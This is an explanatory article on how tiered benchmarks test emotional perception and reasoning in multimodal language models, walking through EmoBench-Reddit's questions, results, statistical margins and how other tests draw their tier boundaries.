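# Testing emotional intelligence in multimodal language models: perception tiers, cognition tiers and the gap between them

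## What a tiered test of emotional intelligence is

In a tiered test of emotional intelligence, researchers question an AI model about images, video clips or text in which people show or describe emotions, and they group the questions into levels by what a good answer requires. Questions in the lower level, the perception tier, ask what is visible or which emotion is present. Questions in the upper level, the cognition tier, ask for causes, intentions, context or implied meaning. Some tests have three levels, and designers disagree about where to divide them. The tests are of practical interest because, as Parks, Atluru and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why We Need a New Framework for Emotional Intelligence in AI*, companies already use emotionally responsive systems in care work, customer service and education, where a model that detects distress but mistakes its cause can do harm.

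*Seeing is Not Understanding* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the EmoBench-Reddit test, gives the example of a photograph of a person crying, captioned "Finally got my acceptance letter!" The picture alone shows that there are tears on the person's face. Identifying the emotion also requires the caption, because people cry from sadness, frustration, relief and joy, and only the caption points towards relief or joy. To explain why the person feels that way, a model has to supply things that neither the picture nor the caption states: that an acceptance letter usually offers a place somewhere, that this person applied for the place and wanted it, and that "finally" suggests a long wait.

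A model can go wrong at any of these points. If it simply ties tears to sadness, it reads the face correctly but picks the wrong emotion. The caption alone is enough to suggest joy, so a model could also pick the right emotion without using the photograph. A correct label therefore does not prove that the model combined the photograph with the caption.

### Emotional intelligence as an ability

In *Emotional Intelligence*, the psychologists Salovey and Mayer (1990) proposed that skill with emotions is a kind of intelligence. They defined it as the part of social intelligence that lets people keep track of their own and others' feelings, tell those feelings apart, and use the information in thinking and acting. Just as important for writing test questions, they held that an emotion typically arises in response to an event that has a good or bad meaning for the person. On this view, someone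 who can name the emotion in a photograph of a person reading a letter, but doesn't know what the letter meant to that person, has understood rather little.

Mayer and Salovey reworked the idea in 1997 into four areas of problem-solving, which they called branches. *The ability model of emotional intelligence* (Mayer, Caruso and Salovey, 2016) revised the list and added skills to it. The table lists the four branches and applies each to the crying person.

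| Branch | Some of the skills it includes | Applied to the photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Perceiving emotions | Reading emotion in faces, voices, language and behaviour; spotting false expressions | Noticing that the person is in a strong emotional state |
| Using emotions to help thinking | Letting a feeling direct attention; calling up a feeling in order to relate to someone else's experience | Recalling one's own good news to grasp what this news is like |
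| Understanding emotions | Labelling emotions; working out their causes and consequences; handling mixed emotions | Calling the emotion relief or joy and tracing it to the letter |
| Managing emotions | Influencing one's own or another person's emotions towards a desired result | Writing a reply that suits the moment |

The four-branch model places both labelling an emotion and finding its cause in the understanding branch, where labelling is among the simpler skills. Many tiered tests split this branch by putting labelling in the perception tier and finding the cause in the cognition tier. The split may be sensible, but citing the four-branch model doesn't justify it.

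Mayer and colleagues describe the four branches as kinds of problem, not separate abilities, and they concede that the evidence on abilities does not show the same four-way division. The standard test built on the model is the Mayer-Salovey-Caruso Emotional Intelligence Test (MSCEIT). When psychologists examined which of its scores rise and fall together from person to person, they found between one and three groupings. Similarly, sorting an AI test's questions into two categories does not establish that answering them requires two different abilities.

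Treating emotional intelligence as an ability settles how to measure it. Mayer and colleagues want test-takers to solve problems that have correct answers, because people are poor judges of their own abilities. The case for this approach is even stronger for language models. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2024) rule out self-report questionnaires for them in *EmoBench*, a text-only test, and Parks and colleagues add that many questionnaire items presuppose someone with experiences and a stable self. An ability test avoids the question of whether a model feels anything, because it measures only how well the model's answers fit the feelings of the people in the material.

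Tiered tests of multimodal models mostly cover perceiving and understanding emotions. In their review of existing tests, Parks and colleagues found several that concentrate on perception and few that examine how a system helps regulate anyone's emotions. One exception is the top tier of the image test in *InsightVQA* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), where a model chooses a suitable aim for a response and ranks possible courses of action from best to worst, which comes close to managing emotions. Another is FACET, the text-only test in *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which adds a third group of tasks and rates how well a model converses with people who describe emotional troubles. Almost nothing in these tests corresponds to the branch of using emotions, probably because much of that branch concerns what a thinker gains from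 their own moods.

Designers of cognition tiers also draw on research into theory of mind, the ability to infer what other people believe, want and feel. Someone with this ability expects a friend to look for her keys where she believes she left them, even if another person has since moved them.

In *Unveiling the Cognitive Compass*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) order the three levels of their test, HitEmotion, by how much they require theory of mind, the ability to infer other people's mental states. At the lowest level, a model identifies what a person feels. At the middle level, it relates the feeling to its setting, and at the highest, it explains why the feeling arose or what a sarcastic speaker wants listeners to understand. In *Emotional Intelligence of Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) decided against using theory-of-mind tasks to measure emotional intelligence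 because the term covers very different skills, from tracking false beliefs to understanding implied meaning, and because typical adults find the tasks so easy that their scores barely differ.

### Putting questions to a model

A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets it answer questions in words. A multimodal language model also accepts images, and sometimes video or sound. In a common design, one component converts the picture into lists of numbers, a second translates those into the form the language model uses for words, and the language model then processes the picture and question together. Some models accept video frames but no sound, and a tester has to know this before counting a missed tone of voice as the model's error.

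Most questions take one of two forms. With multiple choice, the evaluator sends the model the photograph, the caption, a question and, say, four options. A script then compares the chosen letter with the reference answer, which the test's designers treat as correct. This method takes little effort and is repeatable, but a blind guess is right one time in four, and models tend to favour certain positions in a list. To address the position bias, Sabour and colleagues presented every question with its options in four different orders. For each order, they asked the model five times and took its most frequent answer, then averaged accuracy over the four orders.

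With free text, the model writes its own answer, and a person, a formula or another language model has to grade it. The choice between multiple choice and free text matters most in the cognition tier. If "Why is this person crying?" comes with the option "Because the university has admitted her", the test's author has already made the inference and the model only has to recognise it. A free-text question leaves the inference to the model, but the grade is much less certain.

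Evaluators usually test models zero-shot, meaning without worked examples. Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) did this in *EmoBench-M*, a test built on video with sound, to assess what models can already do, and they standardised their instructions across models. Few-shot testing places a few solved items before the real one. Wang and colleagues needed it for some older models, which could not complete their test without help such as two worked examples with the reasoning spelled out. Solved items teach a model the answer format, but they also reveal something about how the test designers assign emotions. Zero-shot and few-shot scores are therefore not comparable, even on identical questions.

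### Why one overall score cannot show the gap

Papers that present tiered tests tend to claim that multimodal models recognise well and explain poorly. Li and colleagues say that models are relatively good at describing the objects, scenes and actions in an image, but weak on intent, emotion, metaphor and sarcasm. Other papers count naming the emotion among the things models do well. Both versions of the claim are about the difference between a perception score and a cognition score, called the perception–cognition gap, so a test that reports a single score cannot support or refute either one.

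The arithmetic is short. Let P be the share of perception questions that a model answers correctly, C the share of cognition questions, and w the proportion of the whole test that consists of perception questions. Then:

overall score = w × P + (1 − w) × C

gap = P − C

Many different combinations of perception and cognition scores produce the same overall score. In a hypothetical example, model A answers 90% of perception questions and 50% of cognition questions correctly, while model B answers 70% of each correctly. On a test with equal numbers of both kinds, each model scores 70%, although A has a gap of 40 percentage points and B has none. The mix of questions also determines which model scores higher. A scores 82% if four in five questions test perception but 58% if only one in five does, while B scores 70% either way.

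Luo and colleagues make this complaint about earlier tests, whose coarse totals don't show the level at which a model's reasoning breaks down. Parks and colleagues distinguish a benchmark, which yields one number for ranking systems, from an index, which reports subscores so that engineers can find where a system fails. Tier scores can show a gap but don't explain it, since the upper tier may also have harder material, vaguer questions or less certain reference answers.

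### From text-only tests to tiers

For roughly two decades, researchers in emotion and computing mostly treated emotion as a labelling problem. They built datasets that pair emotion labels with text, such as DailyDialog and GoEmotions, with images, such as Emotion6 and EMOTIC, and with recordings of speech and song, such as RAVDESS. Datasets of emotion causes followed, but the cause had to appear in the text, so a program could answer by marking a phrase. In an example from Sabour and colleagues, it would extract "getting married" from "I'm getting married soon". Social-IQ, released in 2019, was an early departure from this approach. It had about 1,250 short YouTube clips and 7,500 multiple-choice questions on people's motives, intentions and reactions, which is the kind of material a cognition tier covers, but it was not divided into tiers.

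The first tests made for language models used text. In 2023 Wang and colleagues wrote 40 short scenarios with mixed emotions, such as a student who thinks he did badly in a mathematics competition and then learns he is in the top ten. The model divides ten points among four emotions and is scored on how close its division is to the average of 541 students. *EQ-Bench* (2023) kept the intensity ratings but replaced the scenarios with dialogues, suggesting that the scenarios might be too simple. Work with images was still limited to labelling. *GPT-4V with Emotion* (2023) tested GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that accepts images, on 21 existing recognition datasets.

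Multimodal tests of emotional intelligence took the words "perception" and "cognition" from other work. *MME* (2023), a general benchmark for models that take images, already divided its tasks this way, but its cognition tasks were commonsense reasoning, calculation, translation and code. In early 2024, *Both Matter* (Zhao, Li and colleagues) sorted 88 text datasets into emotion perception, cognition and expression, mainly to train models. Sabour and colleagues came closer to a tiered test. For each person in a scenario, they asked first for the emotion and then for its cause, which the scenario only implied. Someone who loses a possession may be distraught or barely bothered, depending on what it was worth to them.

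Tiered tests for multimodal models first appeared in 2025. Hu and colleagues arranged 13 tasks in three levels, from recognising emotion in speech and song, through conversation, to humour, sarcasm and the reasons for laughter. They took almost all their material from older datasets and used different clips at each level. EmoBench-Reddit, published later that year, instead asks questions at every level about each post. Two other papers came out between these. *Why We Feel* (2025) focuses on what triggered an emotion, while *MME-Emotion* (2025) uses more than 6,000 video clips to cover both the emotional state and the factors behind it.

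The names are easy to confuse. EmoBench, EmoBench-M and EmoBench-Reddit come from three different teams, and both the text collection in *Both Matter* and the test in *Why We Feel* are called EIBench, so it is worth checking which paper a claim about "EmoBench" or "EIBench" refers to.

Tests from 2026 are larger and cover explanation in more depth. HitEmotion combines 24 existing datasets, and the benchmark part of InsightVQA has 30,000 samples. *From Surface to Depth* (Li, He and colleagues, October 2026) introduced CogEmo-Bench, which scores a model on both the emotion it names and its account of the person's appraisal (their evaluation of what the event means for them).

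## One test from start to finish: EmoBench-Reddit

EmoBench-Reddit is small enough to check by hand, and the paper that introduced it, *Seeing is Not Understanding*, is titled after its conclusion. In September 2025 Li and colleagues assembled 350 Reddit posts, each with an image and a text by the person who posted it. They wrote seven questions about each post, 2,450 in all, and tested nine multimodal models on them. Because all seven questions concern the same post, a lower score on the later questions cannot come from a change of pictures, as it can in EmoBench-M.

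Two months later, the same five researchers published a revised version, *Visual Room 2.0* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), with six questions per post, results for ten models and a fuller account of how they chose the material. The two papers overlap so heavily that the second supplies several details missing from the first.

### The posts and their labels

The researchers collected posts from four subreddits, Reddit's themed forums: r/sad, r/happy, r/humor and r/sarcasm, which correspond to the test's four categories. They kept only posts that had both an image and text, whose author had openly stated the emotion or attitude, and that had at least three comments or thirty upvotes, which they took as a weak sign of agreement among readers. From the resulting 2,000 posts, they removed those with text covering more than 40% of the image, those showing a single object or a plain background,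 and those whose image and text did not fit together. This left 350 posts. These details come from the November paper, but the source, categories and total all match the September set, so the two papers very probably describe the same posts.

Reddit users can attach a tag, called a flair, to their posts. Li and colleagues used flairs to confirm each post's category, so the label relies on the user's own description of the post. For sarcasm, this is an advantage over asking annotators to guess, because only the user knows for certain whether a remark was sincere.

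The four labels are an odd set, though, because sadness and happiness are emotions, while humor and sarcasm are ways of saying something. A sarcastic post may come from anger, boredom or affection. Questions about such posts can test whether a model gets the joke, but not whether it can tell anger from disappointment, and Li and colleagues list anger, surprise and jealousy among the emotions still to add. The categories also differ in size, with 108 sarcastic posts, 99 happy, 83 humorous and only 60 sad in the November set. The most striking result in the September paper comes from the sad posts.

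### The seven questions

Four of the seven questions belong to the perception tier and three to the cognition tier. Six are multiple choice, and the other asks for a free-text description. The table gives an invented example of each type, based on the photograph of a crying person captioned "Finally got my acceptance letter!"

| Question | Tier | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | Perception | What colour is the person's jumper? |
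| Object presence | Perception | Which of these objects is in the picture? |
| Object location | Perception | Where is the sheet of paper? |
| Description (free text) | Perception | Describe what the picture shows. |
| Simple inference | Cognition | What has the person probably just been reading? |
| Intent | Cognition | Why did the author share this picture with this caption? |
| Deep reasoning | Cognition | What does the caption suggest about the months before the letter came? |

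Nothing in the perception tier concerns emotion. In the November version, the researchers required the reference descriptions to avoid emotional terms, use the third person and stay within 50 words. A high perception score therefore shows that a model can pick out details such as a blue jumper or a sheet of paper, but not that it can recognise sadness, which some other tests count as perception.

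Li and colleagues produced the annotations using the language model Claude 4 and human checks. According to the November paper, three annotators practised on 20 posts, aiming for 90% agreement, and a fourth person then reviewed every question for difficulty and wording. The annotators' agreement was 0.73 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is respectable, but because it is one figure for the whole set, it would not show whether annotators agreed almost perfectly about the colour of a jumper but disagreed about what "finally" implies. It is also unclear how the researchers arrived at a single value, because Cohen's kappa compares two annotators and they had three.

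### The headline results

The nine models tested in the September paper include GPT-5 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google and GLM-4V-Plus from the Chinese company Zhipu. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro have the highest overall scores. All the scores are for models available in 2025.

On sad posts, GPT-5 answered 97% of the colour questions correctly but only 64% of the deep-reasoning questions. GLM-4V-Plus reached 76% on deep reasoning about the same posts, while most other models scored about 60%. Sarcastic posts were harder still, and no model scored above 63% on deep reasoning about them. Happy and humorous posts were easier. Li and colleagues attribute this to plainer cues, such as smiling faces and scenes of celebration, and to the amount of similar material in training data. They conclude that even the top models are good at perception but poor at reasoning about complex emotions.

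### Where the drop lies

Averaging GPT-5's published scores over the four categories gives a much smaller gap between the tiers, at 3 percentage points. The model gets about 80% on the perception questions and about 77% on the cognition questions. The averages for individual questions vary far more. The two approximate entries in the table are calculated by subtraction from the tier averages.

| Question | Tier | GPT-5, average over the four categories |
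|---|---|---|
| Colour | Perception | 87% |
| Object presence and location | Perception | low 80s (mean of the two) |
| Description | Perception | 68% |
| Simple inference | Cognition | 87% |
| Intent | Cognition | high 70s |
| Deep reasoning | Cognition | 66% |

GPT-5 scores the same on simple inference, a cognition question, as on colour, a perception question. Its two poor results are on description, which tests perception, and deep reasoning, which tests cognition. If one question is chosen to represent each tier, the gap depends heavily on which questions are compared. GPT-5 scores 21 points higher on colour than on deep reasoning, which favours perception, but 19 points higher on simple inference than on description, which favours cognition. The split between tiers therefore doesn't explain much about where GPT-5 loses marks.

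The 3-point gap is no more reliable than the 33-point fall on sad posts, because the description question lowers the perception average. The other three perception questions are multiple choice, but for the description the model has to write a text that a grader compares with a reference. The 68% score may therefore reflect strict grading as much as anything the model failed to see. Without the description, GPT-5's perception average rises to about 84% and the gap to about 7 points. That gap is probably the fairer figure, since it compares only multiple-choice questions.

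The choice of sad posts for the headline also matters, because GPT-5's score falls 33 points from colour to deep reasoning on sad posts but 21 points on average. Most of the difference comes from the colour question. If the average over four categories is 87% and sad posts score 97%, the other three must average about 84%. The sad posts probably happen to have simpler pictures or easier colour questions, which makes the later fall look steeper, since a post's sadness is unlikely to make colours easier to see.

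### The same arithmetic for other models

The November paper reports results for ten models and sorts the six questions into low, middle and high levels within each tier. The questions at the low perception level are mostly about visual attributes such as colour, and at the high level the model writes the description. Many of the averages are identical to those from September, including GPT-5's 87% at the lowest perception level, which suggests that the researchers reused at least part of the earlier run. The table shows scores for three models and the mean of all ten, in per cent. The last four rows are recalculated from the published scores.

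| | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen 2.5 VL-7B | Mean of ten models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception, low | 87.0 | 88.5 | 86.5 | 85.3 |
| Perception, middle | 84.8 | 89.5 | 82.0 | 82.9 |
| Perception, high (description) | 69.0 | 77.0 | 74.3 | 69.0 |
| Cognition, low | 82.0 | 86.5 | 82.0 | 82.3 |
| Cognition, middle | 79.0 | 72.3 | 61.0 | 69.9 |
| Cognition, high | 67.8 | 68.2 | 53.8 | 61.2 |
| Perception average | 80.3 | 85.0 | 80.9 | 79.1 |
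| Cognition average | 76.3 | 75.7 | 65.6 | 71.1 |
| Gap | 4.0 | 9.4 | 15.3 | 8.0 |
| Gap without the description | 9.6 | 13.4 | 18.7 | 13.0 |

Li and colleagues report the 8-point gap in the last column as their main finding. But the easiest questions of the two tiers are only 3 points apart, and scores fall by 16 points within the perception tier and by 21 within the cognition tier. In cognition, 12 of the 21 points are lost between the low and middle levels, where the task changes a good deal. The low-level questions ask whether a statement follows from the post, whether a text matches it, or what action is going on. At the middle level, 159 questions ask for the emotion, 108 concern sarcasm and 83 concern humor. Those numbers match the category sizes exactly (99 happy plus 60 sad makes 159), so each post evidently got the question that suited its label. The 12-point drop therefore comes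 from moving from literal content to emotion and irony, and it is better evidence for the paper's thesis than the tier averages.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's gap is more than twice GPT-5's, even though the two are almost level on cognition, because Gemini scores higher on perception. DeepSeek VL-7B is the weakest of the ten models in both tiers, but its gap is only 6 points because its score of 46.8% on the description pulled down its perception average. A small gap can therefore belong to a model that is good at both tiers or bad at both, and a developer could shrink the gap by making the model worse at perception.

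Qwen 2.5 VL-7B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, comes closest to what the paper's title describes. Its perception average matches GPT-5's, but its cognition average is 11 points lower than GPT-5's. The researchers also compared four sizes of a newer Alibaba model, Qwen3-VL, from 2 billion to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Perception rose from 80% to 84% and cognition from 65% to 75%. The gap therefore narrowed from 15 points to 9, although the researchers describe it as widening. Both comparisons indicate that larger models are better at whatever the cognition questions test, and that the perception questions are too easy to separate large models from small ones.

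The two papers do not fully agree. GPT-5's score for the lowest cognition question is 87% in September and 82% in November, and neither paper explains the change. The November figures also appear to give the four categories equal weight. Of the 60 scores in the main results, 47 end in .00, .25, .50 or .75, as they would if each were the average of four category scores already rounded to whole percentages. The 60 sad posts together would then count as much as the 108 sarcastic ones.

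### How much of a difference could be chance

A test's questions are a sample. Another 60 sad posts from the same subreddit would have produced somewhat different scores, even from the same model. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out how to estimate the size of this effect. For a score s, written as a share between 0 and 1, on n independent questions that a model gets either right or wrong:

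standard error = √(s × (1 − s) / n)

95% margin = 1.96 × standard error

GPT-5 scored 64% on the 60 sad posts. With so few posts, the 95% margin of error is about 12 points, which gives a range of about 52% to 76%. If the 350 posts were split evenly, each category would have about 88, and the same score would have a standard error of 5.1 points and a margin of 10. For a score near 65% on all 350 posts, the margin is 5 points.

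The 95% margin of error for the difference between two scores is 1.96 times the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. The table gives approximate margins for several differences from the two papers, using the November category sizes.

| Comparison | Difference (points) | Margin (points) | Larger than the margin? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 on sad posts: colour against deep reasoning | 33 | 13 | Yes |
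| Deep reasoning on sad posts: GLM-4V-Plus against GPT-5 | 12 | 16 | No |
| Highest cognition level, all posts: Gemini 2.5 Pro against GPT-5 | 0.5 | 7 | No |
| Same level: Gemini 2.5 Pro against Qwen-VL-Max | 6.9 | 7 | Just short |
| Same level: Gemini 2.5 Pro against Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11 | 7 | Yes |
| Same level: GPT-5 against Qwen 2.5 VL-7B | 14 | 7 | Yes |
| GPT-5, September: all perception against all cognition questions | 3 | 3 | Borderline |

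The drop in scores from colour to deep reasoning is real, and so is the best models' advantage over the small ones. The order of the top models is not settled, though. At the highest cognition level, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5, Doubao-vision Pro and GLM-4V-Plus score within 2.5 points of one another, which is too small a difference to choose between them.

GLM-4V-Plus's 76% on sad posts deserves particular suspicion because it is the highest of nine scores. If nine models were equally able and their errors were independent, with a standard error of 6 points each, the highest score would on average be about 9 points above their shared true score. A reader who looks through all 252 scores (9 models, 4 categories and 7 questions) will find some impressive outliers even if they arose by chance alone.

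These margins are probably too wide for comparisons between models, since all the models answered the same questions. If two models tend to fail on the same posts, then a hard batch of posts lowers both scores and leaves the difference alone. Miller recommends using this by working out the difference question by question, which comes to the same as:

standard error of the difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B)

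SE_A and SE_B are the two models' standard errors, and r is the correlation between their scores across questions. If r is 0.5, the margin of error for the difference between GLM-4V-Plus and GPT-5 shrinks from 16 points to just under 12, so the 12-point difference is barely larger than the margin. Whether it actually exceeds the margin depends on the true value of r, which readers can't calculate from the published averages. A test's designers can make that calculation possible by publishing each model's answer to each question.

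Repeating the questions makes scores only somewhat more precise. In the November study, the researchers asked each model every question three times and averaged the results. This reduces the randomness in a model's answers but not the error from the choice of posts. Miller gives an example in which question difficulty varies evenly from impossible to trivial. His formula implies that asking three times instead of once would cut the margin of error there by about a quarter. If a model gives the same answer every time, repeating the questions does not reduce the margin at all.

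The 2,450 questions are not all independent, because several concern the same post, and a model that cannot make out a blurred picture may get several of them wrong. Treating them as independent would give an overall score near 78% a margin of about 1.6 points. If the answers about each post were always all right or all wrong, there would be only 350 independent units, one per post, and the margin would be 4.3 points. The actual margin is between these two figures. Miller gives a correction for such clusters, which tripled the standard error on one reading test with many questions per passage. The 3-point margin for GPT-5's tier gap assumes that all its answers are independent, so it is only a rough guide.

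The formulas above rely on the central limit theorem, which holds that averages of many independent observations follow a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against relying on it for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. EmoBench-Reddit's categories are much smaller than that, and the problem is clearest for scores near 100%. For GPT-5's score of 97% on the colour questions for 60 sad posts, the simple formula gives a range that extends past 100%. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative, gives 89% to 99%. The two methods nearly agree for a score of 64%, so the comparisons of deep-reasoning scores are reasonably sound with either one.

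Ten models are a small sample too. Li and colleagues correlated the models' average perception and cognition scores and found a strong relationship with Pearson's r (0.81) but almost none with Spearman's ρ (0.15), which uses only rank order. They infer that perception and cognition both follow a model's general capacity and that neither causes the other. A simpler explanation is that one outlier produced the high Pearson correlation, because DeepSeek VL-7B scored far below the other nine models in both tiers. Without it, the published averages give a Pearson correlation of about 0.15 as well. The remaining nine models have nearly equal perception scores, so their scores are weak evidence about how perception relates to cognition.

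A similar test would need about 700 posts per category to get the margin of error on the difference between two models down to 5 points, if both score around 65%. If the designers compare the models question by question and the correlation between the models' results is 0.5, they need about 350 per category, which is as many as EmoBench-Reddit has in total.

### Sarcasm

The best deep-reasoning score on sarcastic posts was 63%, with a margin of error of about 9 points on 108 posts. GPT-5 scored one point higher than that on sad posts, so the order of the two categories may partly reflect chance, at least for that model. The fact that none of the nine models scored above 63% on sarcastic posts is stronger evidence that sarcasm is hard. Li and colleagues say it is hard because a model has to notice that the words conflict with the situation, work out what the author meant, and know enough about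 the world and the culture to see why anyone would put it that way.

Similar failures also occur on posts without a sarcastic label. In one case from the November paper, GPT-5 correctly reported a dog's cheerful expression and the joyful tone of the dialogue but missed the sadness that the events implied. In another, it correctly identified which of two characters was crying in which frame but missed the deeper emotional meaning of the suicide attempt by the character who was not crying. Much as in sarcasm, the surface of each post conflicts with its meaning. The researchers chose these two cases because GPT-5 failed on them, so the cases cannot show how often such failures happen, but they do make the explanation more concrete.

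The results for small models are harder to interpret. The November paper mentions a score of only 31% on the second cognition question for sarcastic posts, from the group that contains Qwen 2.5 VL-7B and DeepSeek VL-7B. If the question had four options, guessing would yield 25%, and 31% on 108 posts is within the margin of error, which would suggest that the model was guessing. If it had two options, sarcastic or sincere, guessing would yield 50%, and 31% would mean that the model repeatedly took sarcastic posts at face value. These faults have different remedies, but neither paper gives the number of options, so we can't tell which one the model had.

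### What is missing, and what a new run would need

The same omission affects every multiple-choice score in the test. A score of 66% on deep reasoning is modest if the questions have two options and fairly good if they have four. If the number of options varied between questions, part of the fall in scores from colour to deep reasoning would come from a change in the odds of guessing correctly.

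Li and colleagues also give no human score, so we can't tell how much of the missing 34% a model could reasonably be expected to get. On EmoBench-M, Parks and colleagues report that people scored around 73 out of 100 and the best models about 62, which puts the models 38 points below a perfect score but only 11 below people. If Reddit users who had not seen a post's flair scored 70% on deep reasoning about sarcasm, then 63% would look close to human, and the main finding would be that the questions are ambiguous. If they scored 95%, the paper's conclusion would largely stand.

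Li and colleagues also don't explain what they mean when they say they "regularized" the table of results. They may only have rounded the numbers or put them in a common format. In statistics, though, regularizing usually means pulling extreme values towards the middle, and in machine learning people sometimes use similar words for rescaling. If the researchers did anything of that kind, the scores are no longer plain shares of correct answers, and the gaps and margins worked out above would change.

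The obvious way to settle these points is to run the test again, which is now possible because the researchers released their data with the November paper, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face under the name PCBench. A new run could also include newer models than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the latest in the published results. Some more recent work on sarcasm in images already does. *Dynamic Gated Cross-Modal Fusion with Sarcastic-aware Contrastive Regularization for Multimodal Sarcasm Detection* (2026) uses GPT-5.4, without worked examples, as a baseline on two older datasets, MMSD and MMSD2.0. But scores on those datasets can't replace results on the deep-reasoning question, because the labels only record whether a pairing of image and text is sarcastic, and a model could get that right without being able to explain what the author meant.

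Anyone who repeats the test should first count the answer options and have a few dozen people answer the cognition questions without seeing the flair. Saving each answer with its post would also be worthwhile, because it lets researchers compare models on the same questions and use gated evaluation, in which a cognition answer counts only if the model passed the perception questions on that post.

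## Deciding what each tier asks

The perception questions in EmoBench-Reddit are about colours, objects and scenes. In most other tiered tests, the model has to identify an emotion even in the lowest tier, though designers disagree about whose emotion it should be and whether the model should find it in a picture, a video or a text. Two tests can therefore both show a perception–cognition gap but measure different things.

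### What counts as perception

Luo et al. and Hu et al. start one step above visible facts, with the emotion a person expresses. Both use RAVDESS, a set of recordings of professional actors speaking or singing. The model chooses from eight emotions for speech and six for song. Because the actors use matching words for different emotions, the model has to rely on the face or the voice.

For InsightVQA, Wang and colleagues wrote 20 versions of a question about which emotion fits an image, and they pick one at random for each image. Some versions ask what the person in the picture feels, some ask about the mood of the scene, and others ask what feeling the image evokes. The reference answer is the same whichever version the model receives. This does little harm with a photograph of a crying child, which both shows and evokes sadness. But a picture of a grinning burglar shows amusement and evokes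 fear, so a model could answer the question correctly and still be marked wrong. A designer can avoid this by choosing either expressed or evoked emotion and wording every version to match.

FACET has no images. In its simpler perception task, Lv and colleagues give the model a first-person account and a list of 62 emotions to choose from. For example, the model should pick "loneliness" for a newcomer to a big city whose colleagues stop talking when they see the speaker coming. In the harder task, the speaker hides the emotion. In one example, Mary has found out that her husband deletes his chats with an ex-girlfriend, and she asks whether he would like her to leave the two of them alone. The reference answer is dissatisfaction or anger. In the four-branch model, perceiving emotions includes reading emotion in language and spotting false expressions, but not recognising the colour of a jumper.

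The table sets the five schemes side by side. Questions in quotation marks come from the tests, and the others are paraphrases.

| Test and input | Lowest tier | Middle tier | Highest tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| EmoBench-Reddit: image and the author's text | Perception: "Is there a cat in the image?" | None | Cognition: "What emotion is the author most likely trying to convey with this post?" |
| HitEmotion: images or video, with text and sound for some tasks | Perception and recognition: which of eight emotions does this image convey? | Understanding and analysis: is this clip from a talk humorous? | Cognition and reasoning: why did people laugh here? |
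| EmoBench-M: video with sound and text | Foundational recognition: which of six emotions is the singer expressing? | Conversational understanding: which of seven emotions does this speaker show in a group conversation? | Socially complex analysis: is this remark sarcastic? |
| InsightVQA: image | Perception: "What emotion does the scene seem to express?" | Understanding: "Which two visual cues most directly show sadness?" | Cognition: "What response intent best fits the scene?" |
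| FACET: text | Perception: "What emotion is hidden behind Mary's final statement?" | Cognition: what does Lucy feel when she finds her brother's classmates laughing at a childhood video of her? | Interaction: reply to someone whose boyfriend has cancelled a date |

Identifying the emotion a picture conveys counts as cognition in EmoBench-Reddit and as perception in HitEmotion. The two benchmarks overlap most on memes. In one HitEmotion prompt, Luo and colleagues tell the model to treat a clash between picture and words as a possible sign of irony, and to name the attitude the meme's creator wants viewers to understand. This is almost the same task as naming the emotion a Reddit user wants to convey, but HitEmotion places it at its lowest level.

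Moving the boundary between the tiers can change the gap considerably, even when the model's answers stay the same. Suppose a model correctly answers 90% of questions about visible facts, 60% of those about which emotion is present and 50% of those about causes. If the perception tier contains only visible facts, and the cognition tier contains emotions and causes in equal numbers, the gap is 90 − 55 = 35 points. If the perception tier contains emotions and the cognition tier contains causes, the gap is 60 − 50 = 10 points.

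Other kinds of question also change tier from one benchmark to another. HitEmotion and EmoBench-M put sarcasm in the top tier, but FACET includes it in perception, as one way of hiding an emotion. InsightVQA puts evoked emotion in the bottom tier, while predicting what a film clip makes viewers feel is a top-tier task in HitEmotion. In *Beyond Counting*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) test models on grids of emoji and, like Li and colleagues, count emotional reasoning among the higher abilities.

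A "why" question can be about the evidence for an emotion or about its cause. InsightVQA's understanding tier is supposed to cover why an emotion appears in an image, but Wang and colleagues restrict the answers to visible evidence and exclude guesses about hidden mental states. For a photograph of a crying person, the reference answer is tears and a furrowed brow. These details are evidence that the person is sad, but they don't explain what caused the sadness. In EmoBench-Reddit, the deep-reasoning questions can go beyond the picture to the post author's circumstances.

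### Same items or separate datasets

EmoBench-Reddit and InsightVQA base their questions at every tier on the same item. HitEmotion and EmoBench-M use different datasets for different tiers, so the subject matter, the difficulty and often the answer format change along with the tier.

In EmoBench-M, the lowest level consists of acted speech and song, opinion videos and comments on the stock market, while the highest uses talks and television comedy. A model could do worse on the comedy because it misses a reference to an earlier scene, which has little to do with the step from perception to cognition. The levels also differ in the number of answer options, so someone guessing blindly would average about 23% over the five tasks of the lowest level but 50% on humour and sarcasm, the two multiple-choice tasks of the highest. This may help explain why Gemini 3.0 Pro, the best model in the test,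 scores higher on the highest level than on the lowest.

The middle level of HitEmotion has some tasks that barely involve emotion. In one, the model looks at a product photograph and infers a property that the description leaves out. In another, it decides whether a post supports or disputes a claim about a corporate merger. A low average on this level could therefore come from poor knowledge of clothing or business.

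Separate datasets have advantages. Luo and colleagues used years of existing annotation to assemble about 20,000 examples, far more than EmoBench-Reddit has. Designers can also choose material that suits each question. Acted recordings are good for testing whether a model hears anger in a voice, but not for asking what the words imply about the actor's life, because the lines are scripted. If every item has to support every question, designers end up writing forced questions about plain items or keeping only unusual items.

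InsightVQA has perception questions for 138,008 images, but understanding questions for only 110,094 and cognition questions for 59,872. Wang and colleagues apply further quality checks at each stage, so the images that reach the cognition tier may be clearer or more typical than the rest. For a fair comparison, an evaluator would have to calculate the gap using only images that have questions in all three tiers.

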